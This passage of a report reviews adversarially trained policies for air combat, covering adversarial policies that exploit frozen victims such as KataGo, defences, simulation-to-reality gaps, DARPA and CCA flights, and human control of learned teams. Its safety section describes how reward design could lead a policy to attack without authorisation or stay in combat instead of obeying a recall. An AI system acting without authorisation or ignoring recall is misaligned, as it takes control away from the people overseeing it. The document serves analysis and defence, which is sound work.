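Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that the adversaries in the groups of three might have been weaker, so they also tested the robots with altered friction and mass. The hopping robot's average reward was 472 with no adversary in training, 913 with one and 1,598 with three. More than three brought no further improvement. For a four-legged robot, training with three adversaries was barely better than training with one (3,272 against 3,206), so the benefit varies a lot between tasks.

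This study is closer to perturbation training than to a fight, because the adversaries only disturbed the robot's actions and had no bodies or goals of their own. The control method also matters, as well as the variety in training. *ASGARD* (2026) presents a drone controller that trained with interference on its pitch commands alone and then faced interference on three other control channels. It completed 77% of its missions, against 49% for an earlier method with the same training. Most of the gap came from interference on roll, where the new controller completed 80% and the older one 18%. With interference on thrust, the figures were 60% and 50%.

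The drone pursuit study by Sánchez Roncero and colleagues comes closer to combat because both sides were trying to win. The study compared three training methods by playing each one's final policies against those of the other two. Each method's score was the lower of its win rates as pursuer and evader, so a strong pursuer couldn't make up for a weak evader. Training against a pool of opponents, with extra matches against difficult ones, scored 0.59. Sampling equally from a pool scored 0.40, and training against only the latest opponent scored 0.27.

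These scores probably exaggerate the differences. No method played against its own policies, so the strongest method faced only weaker opponents and the weakest faced only stronger ones. When the researchers varied the starting positions, the order stayed the same but the scores fell to 0.44, 0.19 and 0.15. The researchers also tried an arena 1.5 times as large in each dimension, but retrained the policies for it first. This tests whether the training method works in a larger space, not how well the original policies would do there.

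The best-scoring pursuer was worse than the equal-sampling pursuer at catching a drone that hovered in place. Testing only against difficult opponents would not have revealed this weakness. The training method gave hovering, circling and figure-eight targets a single difficulty score, so success against the moving targets reduced practice against the stationary one. Giving the hovering target its own score fixed the problem.

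Sánchez Roncero and colleagues then flew the policies on two real drones, each weighing about 40 grams, without further training. Cameras around the arena tracked both drones. The pursuer from the best-scoring method flew in 31 of the 42 flights and caught its target in 27 of those 31. In five flights against the evader from the equal-sampling method, it caught its target twice and left the arena twice. The flights were too few to estimate win rates, but they show that the learned behaviour carried over to real drones, including against opponents from other training methods. The researchers did not train a new adversary against the final policies.

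### Opponents trained to beat a frozen policy

A frozen policy is a fixed opponent, so learning to beat it is an ordinary single-agent problem. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers in this way against frozen policies for simulated robot sports. These "victims" had trained by self-play against earlier versions of their opponents. The attackers could play against the victims any number of times but couldn't inspect their networks.

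In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a humanoid blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of its matches against the runner. The adversarial blocker won 86%, with less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. It fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up. The runner could easily have gone past it, but fell over without being touched.

Hiding the blocker's position from the runner raised the runner's win rate against the adversary to 99%, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. The adversary had therefore been winning by affecting what the runner observed. Its particular behavior made the runner's network fail. Unfamiliar behavior alone was not enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

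More training made the runner better only against the adversary used in that training. The runner then lost to that adversary only about 10% of the time. But when the researchers repeated the attack on the improved runner, a new adversary won at least as often as the first had before the extra training. The new adversary won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

These victims were far from perfect players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a more skilled player has such weaknesses too, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't search ahead before moving, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

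The researchers blocked this trick with a fixed rule and repeated the attack. The second adversary, trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, won by getting KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. It won over 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. If black and white are about equally likely to win, KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

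KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. This is a cycle like the one between policies A, B and C, at a level of play where some researchers had expected cycles to become rare.

### Attempts at defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried one of them, adding positions from the known attack to its training. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after the researchers trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computation used to train the defence, it won 92% of games. Another adversary exploited an entirely different weakness.

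The researchers then ran nine rounds of training, in each of which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, so a test against that pool would have made it look secure. But a new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 81% of games against it at a moderate level of search. The new adversary used another version of the ring attack. Human players find the versions similar and about equally easy to stop, but KataGo hadn't learned what they had in common.

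Replacing the program's neural network with a very different type didn't remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since an opponent that chooses moves the same way as the learner is unlikely to explore such positions. The defences did give some protection. Attacks on the hardened programs generally took more effort when those programs searched further ahead, and the strongest adversary won only 42% of games against the final program at a very high level of search. The air combat policies described earlier choose their actions directly, without a search that could offer similar protection.

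Policies trained against a larger variety of opponents might hold up better. Czempin and Gleave tested this in two simple games by training policies against populations of opponents, then freezing the policies and training new adversaries to beat them. In a game of tag on a grid, the adversaries needed fewer than 15 million training steps, on average, to beat policies that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Training with 80 opponents nearly doubled the number of steps an adversary needed, but adversaries that kept training still beat the policies on average. The defender also used 81 times as much computation, because each of the 80 opponents had to train too.

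In the other game, training with two opponents protected a policy as well as training with sixteen. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, which may have little to do with how complicated the game looks. Nobody knows how many opponents would be needed for team air combat. If the number is large, training would be difficult, because a single run can already take weeks.

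### From games to aircraft

Applying these results to military aircraft means claiming both that trained air combat teams have similar weaknesses and that an enemy could find and use them.

There is a fairly strong case that air combat policies have weaknesses similar to KataGo's, because researchers train them in the same kinds of ways, including self-play and opponent pools. KataGo also had advantages that air combat teams lack: it could see the whole board, it trained under the exact rules of the real game, and it had far more computation. Wang and colleagues chose it because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. An air combat team trained for a few days in a simplified simulator is unlikely to be harder to exploit than KataGo.

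An aircraft has to keep flying, which limits what an adversary can do. It can't collapse on the ground to confuse its opponent, for example. Gleave and colleagues also tested a sumo game with a similar limit, in which a robot that falls over loses at once. The adversary had to stay stable, and it did better than normal opponents against only one of three victims.

Attacks were also less effective when the adversary could influence fewer of the victim's inputs. In the sumo games, the victim received 24 numbers describing the adversary's body position when the robots were humanoid and 15 when they were four-legged, and the four-legged robots were much harder to exploit. In Li and colleagues' simulation, an aircraft receives only 11 numbers about the nearest opponent and incoming threat, which is some reason to expect its policy to be harder to exploit. However, Czempin and Gleave found successful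 attacks in simpler games than these. In one of them, the attack worked only after they added a channel for messages between the two sides, even though the messages had no effect on the game. Adding inputs that an opponent can influence can therefore make a policy easier to exploit.

It's less clear that an enemy could find a weakness in practice. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which develops attacks on teams with partial observations, points out that most earlier work lets the attacker play against the victim, observe everything and rely on the victim staying the same. An enemy air force would normally have no such access. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries trained for 20 million steps, while real fights would provide a tiny fraction of that experience, and the enemy could lose an aircraft and its pilot in each failed attempt.

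An enemy could obtain the policy's software by recovering it from a crashed aircraft or stealing it from a developer. The risk of capture grows with the number of aircraft that carry the policy. With a working copy and a good simulator, the enemy could develop an attack against it, much as researchers have done. Encryption could make the software harder to copy, and an attack developed in an inaccurate simulator might fail in the air.

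An enemy without a copy of the policy could record the aircraft's behaviour over months of exercises and fights, and train a network to imitate it. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) partly supports this idea. Its adversaries used a model that learned to imitate the victim, and they did better than adversaries from earlier methods. However, the model learned from matches the adversary itself had played against the victim, so the result doesn't show that observation from a distance is enough. An imitation is also least reliable in unusual situations, which few recordings cover, and the attacks on the robots and on KataGo worked by creating such situations.

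An enemy might also need fewer trials than these experiments suggest. Wu and colleagues trained policies to adapt to many simulated opponents, which let the policies adapt to an unknown opponent after only a few interactions in two poker games and a simple form of soccer. An air force could prepare the same way, but its simulated opponents would have to resemble the real one, and a team air fight is much more complicated than these games.

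Most worryingly, an enemy might be able to find a team's weaknesses without any access to it. The ring attack on KataGo also beat other strong Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out. An enemy could train its own team with published methods, search that team for weaknesses and try the same attacks on its opponent's team. Attacks may transfer less well between air combat teams, which differ in their aircraft, sensors and rewards, than between Go programs, which all learn the same game through self-play. Researchers could measure this by training an adversary against one group's team and playing it against another's, but closed code makes such tests difficult.

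The defender can respond by changing the policy regularly or choosing between several policies before each mission, but each policy needs its own safety testing. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. But the longer a frozen policy stays in service, the more time an enemy has to study it. Czempin and Gleave argue that training against a population of opponents, possibly combined with limits on how often an attacker can play against the policy, could stop attackers with few resources. They think it unlikely to stop a nation-state, the most likely attacker in air combat.

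Developers can look for weaknesses before settling how much access an enemy would get. They already have the policy and the simulator, so they can train new adversaries themselves and run as many trials as their computing resources allow. They should train from several different starting points and report how long the training lasted, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. In the Go arms race, three of the nine adversaries did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat, and those programs looked secure until the last adversary beat them too.

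## Contests with human pilots and flights of real aircraft

Skilled pilots are another kind of opponent absent from a policy's training, and they can change tactics between rounds. In August 2020, an agent from the US company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five rounds to none in a simulator. The match was part of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest held by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative US military research.

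DARPA held the trials to reduce the risks of a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which aimed to build trust in autonomous air combat and to end with flights of full-size aircraft. DARPA chose eight teams to take part. Entries ranged from hand-written rules to networks that learned the whole task.

### What the simulated fights tested

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023), Pope, Ide and colleagues describe the contest rules and the entry they built for Lockheed Martin. Two simulated F-16s fought for up to five minutes. An aircraft reduced its opponent's health, without firing simulated shots, whenever it pointed its nose almost exactly at the opponent from within a certain range of distances. An aircraft lost the round if its health reached zero or it flew too low. If time ran out, the round was a draw.

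The simulator gave each agent the opponent's exact position, velocity, orientation, rate of turn and remaining health, with no sensor noise. A human pilot has to estimate most of this by eye. The agents could also adjust their controls 50 times a second. The flying was fairly realistic because the flight physics came from JSBSim, which Selmonaj and colleagues later used for team combat. But the agents had no teammates and almost nothing was hidden from them, so the trials did not include the two things that make a Dec-POMDP hard.

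The scoring also allowed behaviour that would be dangerous in real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's agent made aggressive head-on attacks, and the rules that Pope and colleagues list include no penalty for a near miss or a collision. Under those rules, an agent has no reason to avoid flying straight at its opponent, whereas the human pilots had trained in real aircraft, where collisions are a risk.

Five rounds are also a small sample. Leaving draws aside, an agent that wins only 55% of its rounds would still win five in a row about 5% of the time. Given the score, Heron's agent was probably better than this pilot under these rules, but we can't tell by how much. The pilot also had little chance to find and exploit a weakness in such a short match. A series of a hundred rounds, with time between rounds to study recordings, would have been a much better test of whether a pilot could do so.

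The four teams that reached the last day could each play five rounds against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Heron's agent won all five of its rounds, and Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's did too, so accounts that credit either company with a 5-0 win over a human pilot can be right. Heron's agent beat Lockheed Martin's in the tournament final, although their scores against people were the same. Once an agent reliably beats a human opponent, further wins against people can't show how it compares with other agents.

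### How Lockheed Martin's agent worked

The agent had a two-level hierarchical policy. The lower level had three policies, one trained to gain a good position and two trained to score, with one of those two taking more risks than the other. An upper policy chose among the three ten times a second. Each lower policy could fight a whole round alone, so the upper policy chose between styles of fighting, whereas many hierarchies divide a task into stages. The researchers trained the lower policies first and then froze them, as Selmonaj and colleagues later did.

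People still shaped much of the agent's behaviour. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the lower-level policies, and the researchers revised the rewards until the behaviour looked right.

To train both levels, the researchers used *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. Leaving out the discount factor, it maximises

E[ Σₜ ( rₜ + αH(π(· | sₜ)) ) ]

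Here rₜ is the ordinary reward, and H is the *entropy* of the policy, which measures how unpredictable its action is. For a choice between two actions, H is 0 if the policy always picks the same one and about 0.69 if it picks each half the time. The number α sets how much weight entropy gets relative to reward. The entropy term keeps the agent exploring, and where two actions are equally good, it keeps both available. Soft actor-critic can also learn from experience that older versions of the policy collected, which helps when the simulator is slow. MAPPO can't reuse old experience in the same way.

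The agent trained against thirty opponents as well as itself. At first, it met only easy scripted opponents. Once it won more often than it lost, the researchers added its own earlier versions, its separate lower policies, and agents meant to imitate rival teams. They then sampled difficult opponents more often, while giving every opponent at least a small share of the matches. Later researchers used similar opponent pools with difficulty-matched sampling for teams.

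Before the final, Pope and colleagues compared thirteen versions of Lockheed Martin's agent. Each version played 100 matches against each of three opponents. They chose the first version itself and two of the lower policies as opponents because these resembled earlier agents from rival teams. The first version won 157 of its 300 matches and lost 105, while the submitted version won 191 and lost 57. This is a large improvement, but Heron's final agent was a harder test because its developers had been improving it too, and Lockheed Martin's agent lost to it.

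The team also noticed that the same agent could win a fight on one computer and lose the same fight on another. Different models of graphics processor, running the same network and software on the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The researchers suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, but hadn't confirmed it.

A five-minute fight contains 15,000 decisions, so a tiny difference has many chances to grow. If a difference of one millionth grew by just 0.1% at each decision, it would be larger than 3 by the end. The team cut off the later decimal places of the agent's inputs and outputs during training, which made its behaviour more consistent. Test results for a military system on one computer may therefore not apply exactly to another, even if the policy is unchanged.

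### Why simulated skill may not transfer

The simulation-to-reality gap is usually substantial. A real aircraft may be heavier than its model or respond more slowly. Its sensors have noise and blind spots, and messages from teammates can arrive late. A real opponent may also behave unlike any in the simulator.

Delay shows how a policy can be excellent in simulation and useless outside it. Suppose an aircraft is 1 metre off its path, and a policy corrects a fraction k of the error it observes at every step. In a simulator without delay, the best choice is k = 1, which removes the error in one step. If observations on the real vehicle arrive one step late, the error e follows

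eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k·eₜ₋₁

With k = 1, the delay means the policy still observes the old error after correcting it, so it makes the same correction again. The aircraft swings between 1 metre on one side and 1 metre on the other and never settles. With k = 0.25, the policy corrects the error more slowly in the simulator, but the aircraft settles with or without the delay.

*Domain randomisation* is a common way to get the second kind of policy. Instead of training in one simulator, researchers vary its physical properties at random and look for the policy that does best on average:

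J(π) = E_ξ[ V(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ (xi) stands for one set of properties, such as mass, drag and delay, and V(π, ξ) is the expected return of policy π with those properties. The resulting policy performs somewhat worse in any one simulator than a policy trained only for it, but it works in many. Like training against an opponent pool, this training prepares the policy only for the variations that somebody thought to include.

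Pope and colleagues recognised that their agent wasn't ready for a real aircraft. They planned to add imperfect information and randomised simulators, then fly small aircraft before full-size ones.

### Racing drones

Drone racing is an openly documented case of policies trained among other agents crossing this gap. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced up to four 220-gram, four-rotor drones around a 75-metre indoor circuit with seven gates, at speeds of up to 22 metres per second. The drones competed individually, not in teams, but each had to anticipate the others, and a collision could destroy the hardware.

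The researchers call their training method league-play. A single policy learns, usually against earlier versions of itself, but in a quarter of cases against opponents from a fixed set of 20 other policies. Four of these had trained alone and ignore other drones, while sixteen came from a group of four policies that trained together. AlphaStar's league training inspired the method, but under this report's definitions it is opponent-pool training, as is the "league-play" of Selmonaj and colleagues.

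To prepare the policy for real drones, the researchers randomised the simulated thrust, drag and mass, added delays and measurement noise, and sometimes hid an opponent's position. They also modelled downwash, the air that a drone's propellers push onto anything flying below it. The policy then flew real drones without further training.

The human competitor was Marvin Schaepper, five-time Swiss national champion. The table gives the average share of a three-lap race that each side completed before crashing or finishing.

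| Type of race | Number of real races | Learned policy | Schaepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13 for the policy, 10 for Schaepper | 100% | 100% |
| Two learned drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Three learned drones | 3 | 100% | – |
| Four learned drones | 3 | 91% | – |
| One learned drone and Schaepper | 5 | 100% | 53% |
| Three learned drones and Schaepper | 4 | 92% | 58% |

The learned drones beat Schaepper in every race except one, in which two of them collided and he finished second. He had taken no part in the training, so this is good evidence that the policy can cope with an unfamiliar human, but it comes from only nine races against one person.

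The conditions favoured the learned drones. A system of 42 cameras gave each of them every competitor's position and speed, while Schaepper flew using the view from his drone's camera. The start also helped them. In solo trials, the policy's best first lap was 1.1 seconds faster than his, but when both crossed the first gate at speed, their best laps differed by only 0.09 seconds. The learned drones began from a hover, whereas he preferred to take off from a stand. He usually fell behind early and then took risks to catch up, which he said made crashes more likely. Geles and colleagues conclude that the policy keeps consistent safety margins under competitive pressure, which may be true, but the learned drones were seldom far behind a human and so faced less pressure than Schaepper did.

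The headline claim that the method halves collisions comes from simulation. When copies of one policy raced each other in groups of up to eight, the league-play policy's average crash rate was 23%, compared with 78% for policies trained alone. That is a reduction of more than half, but the policies trained alone couldn't observe other drones. In four-drone races, drones flying these policies all took the same line and had an 85% chance of colliding at the first gate.

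Comparisons with other multi-agent methods are more informative. In some 64,000 simulated races between policies trained with different methods, the league-play policy completed more of the race than any other. Policies trained only against their own past versions completed about 80%. The league-play policy had trained against two of the rival kinds of policy, so some of its opponents resembled those it had trained against. Against copies of itself, it completed about 90% of a race with four drones but only 56% with eight drones, twice as many as in training.

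Four policies that trained together avoided one another almost perfectly because each had settled on a different racing line. But when each raced against copies of itself, the share of the race completed fell to about 60%. The two aircraft that had learned different conventions for conflicting sensor readings had the same problem, and a group of aircraft that flies well together in a demonstration may have it too.

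The policies that had trained alone won the most simulated races, even though they crashed far more often than the others. Whether the league-play policy is better therefore depends on how much worse crashing is than finishing second. One number in the researchers' reward controls how strongly a drone avoids getting close to others, and raising it makes the drones safer but slower. Anyone training aircraft for combat would face a similar choice, and a win rate alone wouldn't show what they had chosen.

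Geles and colleagues did this research for civilian and sporting purposes, and they discourage uses that could harm people.

### AI agents in crewed fighters

DARPA flew the ACE programme's agents on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has used for experiments since 1992. It was built to imitate the handling of other aircraft, and researchers can load different control software into it, so they can easily test successive versions of an agent. Its normal crew includes a safety pilot.

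From 2023, the X-62A flew close-range manoeuvres against an F-16 with a human pilot (El Cronista, *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*). The Air Force and DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 and presented them as a breakthrough in machine learning. The X-62A fought without a teammate. DARPA (2026) describes these flights as proof that an AI agent can pilot a fighter in a dogfight, but gives no scores. The flights are evidence that software can control a real fighter in close manoeuvres with a safety pilot aboard. Without scores, outsiders can't tell how well the agents fought or how much worse they were than in simulation.

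In April 2026, the X-62A completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 training jet in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin figures reported by El Cronista. An infrared sensor under the X-62A tracked the T-38, and an AI agent used the sensor's data to steer towards it. This was an advance on the AlphaDogfight Trials, where the simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position. But the success rate can't be calculated without the number of attempts, and an intercept is easier than a fight if the target doesn't try to escape. It is unclear from this account whether the agent had learned its behaviour.

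The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so its flights couldn't show whether ordinary fighters could carry such software. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was controlling a standard F-16 fitted with a new kit. The kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, and the Air Force has converted several F-16s this way under a programme called VENOM. A pilot in the cockpit monitors the system and can switch between human and AI control, an arrangement called "human on the loop". Runtime assurance is meant to automate the pilot's role by having a separate monitor pass control to a trusted backup.

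DARPA's announcement covers the aircraft and its equipment, but not how the agent was trained or what opponents, if any, it had faced. The flights so far mainly show that the Air Force can now test agents in ordinary fighters.

The next step is a DARPA programme called Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), which will use the converted F-16s to test several agents in the air. Its goal is beyond-visual-range combat between groups of aircraft. According to Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat*, the programme will expand from single aircraft to several over the next 12 to 24 months. James Valpiani, who managed the programme until July, said that "many hard questions remain concerning the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI".

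These tests could reveal problems that simulations miss. In a simulator, the designer sets when teammates' messages arrive, and each aircraft's clock and position are exact. Two real F-16s may have slightly inconsistent position estimates, and one may receive a message after the other has changed course. A policy that relied on perfect coordination in training could then fail even though each aircraft was flying normally.

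### Uncrewed aircraft in groups

Groups of uncrewed aircraft have already flown, but much less detail is public about these flights than about the racing drones. Several of these flights used Hivemind, control software from the US company Shield AI.

In December 2025, the US Navy flew two target drones under Hivemind's control off California. According to NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026), the drones defended assigned areas against two simulated aircraft while a simulated F/A-18 fighter directed them. Using simulated opponents is safer and cheaper than using real ones, and it lets testers repeat a scenario. But real sensors can't detect simulated aircraft, so the drones' information about their opponents must have come from the simulation. The test therefore covered real flight and coordination, but not whether the drones could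 find an opponent with their own sensors.

The US Air Force is buying larger uncrewed aircraft to accompany crewed fighters under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. It wants 500 of a total fleet of 1,000 to be ready for combat by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*. One design is the YFQ-44A, made by the US company Anduril. Hivemind first flew on it in February 2026, and Shield AI's *Hivemind Successfully Completes First CCA Flight Test Aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A Aircraft* (2026) describes the test as a demonstration of full integration. That June, Shield AI (2026) announced a production contract to supply the programme's control software.

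In October, an F-22 pilot directed a single uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight. The pilot gave broad instructions, which software on the YFQ-44A turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the Air Force disclosed neither the manoeuvres nor details of the software. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that Shield AI has since said the software was Hivemind. This division of work resembles a hierarchical policy with a person at the upper level. Conventional software can also carry out broad instructions, so we can't conclude that the lower level was learned.

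Later that month, on 26 October, several CCA aircraft flew in formation for the first time and practised joint tactics for long-range air combat. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, credits Hivemind with enabling the flight. Of the full-size aircraft flights described so far, this one comes closest to the team problem that researchers study in simulation. However, Shield AI didn't disclose the number or models of aircraft involved, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The Air Force had awarded the software's production contract four months before the flight.

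UA.News reports that Shield AI also hopes the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. That schedule would leave only a few hours to test each new version.

In June 2026, Shield AI (2026) said that it and its partner Destinus had also used Hivemind in Segovia, Spain, to demonstrate coordinated flights of interceptors designed to stop hostile drones. This is the companies' own account of their product, so it's weaker evidence than a published experiment whose results others can examine.

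### Whether a learned team has flown against opponents

The public record on the military flights is uneven, especially on how the controllers were made.

| Flight | Was the controller learned? | Did real aircraft cooperate? | Who could direct or stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, from 2023 | Announced as machine learning | No | A safety pilot aboard |
| Navy target drones, December 2025 | Unclear | Yes, two | A simulated F/A-18 gave directions; means of stopping the drones unclear |
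| X-62A intercepts, April 2026 | Unclear | No | The aircraft normally carries a safety pilot |
| Interceptors in Spain, June 2026 | Unclear | Yes, according to the companies | Unclear |
| Converted F-16, June and July 2026 | "AI agent", training unclear | No | A pilot aboard, using a switch |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | Unclear | Yes, one crewed and one uncrewed | The F-22 pilot gave broad orders; means of stopping it unclear |
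| CCA formation, October 2026 | Unclear | Yes, number undisclosed | Unclear |

None of these flights provides public evidence that a team policy trained against adversaries works in real aircraft. Developers may well have trained some of the controllers this way without saying so, since they have commercial and military reasons to keep their methods secret. But "AI-enabled" can describe anything from a trained network to a conventional planner, and aircraft can cooperate using either. All but one of the flights were American, so they don't show what other air forces have flown.

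Experiments with small drones come closer to team air combat. The racing drones trained against opponents and flew in groups, but each competed to finish first. In pursuit experiments, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained policies against adversaries and flew them on real drones, but with only one aircraft on each side. A convincing test would combine these features, with at least two aircraft that share a goal, use their own sensors and fly against real opponents they haven't trained with. The developers would also need to publish how they trained the policy and how many attempts failed, so that others could compare its performance in flight and in simulation.

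## Safety and human control of learned teams

Passing such a test would show that a team can win. To use the team safely, people also need to know how it behaves when an attack would be wrong, and whether they can direct it or call it back.

### What the rewards leave out

Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both base their rewards on the result of the fight, position and missile threats. Liu and colleagues also penalise leaving the combat area. Neither reward has a term for identifying an aircraft before attacking it, having a person's authorisation, holding back or obeying a recall.

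This is a reasonable simplification for research on coordination, because both simulations contain only two teams and every aircraft outside the team is an opponent. But the observations, like the rewards, don't account for neutral aircraft or instructions from a person, so a policy can't respond to either.

A penalty for unauthorised actions doesn't fix this on its own. Suppose an action gets a reward of 1 when a person has authorised it and −5 when nobody has, not acting gets 0, and 90% of cases are authorised. A policy that can't observe the authorisation has to treat all cases alike. Always acting averages 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the policy learns to act every time, and one action in ten is unauthorised. If the penalty is 20, always acting averages −1.1, so the policy learns never to act. Only a policy that observes the authorisation can learn to act in just the authorised cases, which averages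 0.9 with either penalty.

A recalled aircraft would have to leave the combat area, but the training in two studies teaches policies to stay in it. In Li and colleagues' simulation, an aircraft that reaches the boundary counts as destroyed. In Liu and colleagues' version, crossing it reduces the reward and ends the match.

The study of three-dimensional air combat by Selmonaj and colleagues comes closest to rewarding restraint, with a small penalty for every shot. This discourages wasted shots, but the penalty is the same whatever the target.

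### Penalties, limits and locks

Even if the policy can observe the information relevant to a rule, the designer still has to choose the size of the penalty for breaking it. If the penalty is too small, breaking the rule is worthwhile when it helps the team win, but a penalty that is too large may make the team avoid doing anything useful. The extra friendly-fire penalty in the two-dimensional study pushed teams in that direction.

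*Constrained learning* lets the designer set a limit instead of a price:

maximise V(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here V(π) is the expected return of the joint policy π, C(π) is the expected number of breaches per episode, and d is the limit. A common method turns this into an ordinary reward problem by maximising

V(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where the algorithm adjusts the penalty λ (lambda) as training proceeds. Suppose the limit is one breach per 100 episodes and the team commits four. The algorithm raises λ, so each breach costs more. Once the team is below the limit, λ falls again, though never below zero.

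The limit applies to an average, so a policy trained on 100 equally common situations can meet a 1% limit while breaking the rule every time in one of them and never in the others. A limit on each aircraft is also looser than the same limit on the team, because four aircraft that each stay within 1% can together produce a breach in up to 4% of episodes.

The simulator also has to be able to count breaches. It can easily detect an aircraft entering a closed area. It can also record an attack on a neutral aircraft, if the designers include neutral aircraft and make them realistically hard to tell from opponents. But no simulator can determine whether an attack was justified unless someone has already written a rule for deciding that. A policy that stays within its limit against the training opponents may also exceed it against new ones, for the same reasons that its win rate may fall.

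A lock outside the policy enforces some rules more reliably than training does. The software can remove an action from the policy's choices unless a valid authorisation is present, whatever the policy has learned. Developers should train the policy with the lock in place, because otherwise it may prepare for an attack that the software will block. The lock controls only the action itself, so an aircraft that can't fire can still fly aggressively towards another, whose pilot has no way of knowing about the lock.

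### Setting the goal

To control a team, a person has to be able to set its goal, understand its plan, intervene in time and recall the team.

Hierarchical policies may make it easy for a person to set the goal by taking the place of the upper policy and giving orders to the lower ones, but this depends on how the lower policies were trained.

Because Liu and colleagues train both levels together, the action policy is trained on each numbered role only in situations where the learned upper policy chose it. If a person assigns a role in a situation where the upper policy almost never chose it, the training does not determine what the aircraft will do. The numbers may also change meaning if the researchers retrain the system, much as two pairs of aircraft can settle on different conventions.

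Selmonaj and colleagues' design is better suited to a human commander because its lower policies were trained before any commander existed, so they don't depend on a learned commander's habits. But the person could only order an aircraft to attack, gain a good position or defend, not to identify another aircraft, escort it or go home. The reward for defending depends on increasing the distance from the nearest opponent, so an aircraft ordered to defend might fly away from its base. Selmonaj and colleagues also acknowledge that fixed lower policies may adapt poorly to new situations.

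Speed is another obstacle. If each low-level decision takes one step of the researchers' simulator, the commander makes a new choice for every aircraft at least once every 0.15 seconds, which no person could do for ten aircraft. A person could leave each order in place for longer, but the researchers haven't tested how the team fights that way.

The published win rates don't apply to teams with a human commander. The learned commanders mostly beat opponents that followed randomly chosen orders, so the choice of orders matters. A person would presumably choose orders better than chance but more slowly than a learned commander, and only an experiment could show how well the team would do.

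The group has built a system that could support such an experiment. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) connected their agents to VR-Forces, a simulator that defence organisations use. People in a simulated cockpit fly with or against the agents. But each person flies an aircraft and doesn't take over the commander's job, and the researchers have left feedback from real pilots for future work.

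It may be more practical to keep the learned commander and have a person give it broad instructions at a pace a person can manage. The commander would need to receive those instructions as inputs and train on episodes in which they vary, including some in which obeying means giving up a likely win. Developers could then measure how often the team obeys separately from how often it wins.

### Understanding the plan

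A hierarchy makes it easier to record what a team is doing. Selmonaj and colleagues counted how often their commanders chose each behaviour. With three aircraft per side, one commander chose to attack 76% of the time and to defend 4% of the time. With ten, the figures were 72% and 7%, which the researchers describe as more cautious. The counts don't explain this change. The researchers suggest examining the conditions that lead to each choice, but they didn't do so in that study.

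*Reward decomposition* gives a more direct explanation. Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024) apply it to an agent for close air combat in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat*. Instead of learning one value for each action, an agent can learn a separate value for each part of the reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Suppose turning is worth 4 for position and −1 for safety, while flying straight is worth 1 for each. Turning has the higher total, 3 against 2, but the separate values show that the agent is giving up some safety for a better position. Saldiran and colleagues report that their system identified strengths and weaknesses in the agent's tactics across different situations.

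This kind of explanation can only refer to terms in the reward. If the reward has no term for identification, the explanation can't show that the agent ignored it. A person might find the account of position and safety convincing and not notice that identification is missing.

Teams are harder to explain because each member acts on different information. Boggess, Kraus and Feng point out in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most explanation methods for multi-agent learning assume central control. When agents act separately, they can complete their tasks in a different order each time they follow the same joint policy. The researchers therefore propose summaries that show which tasks must come before others and where agents cooperate, and answers to questions such as when an agent will do something.

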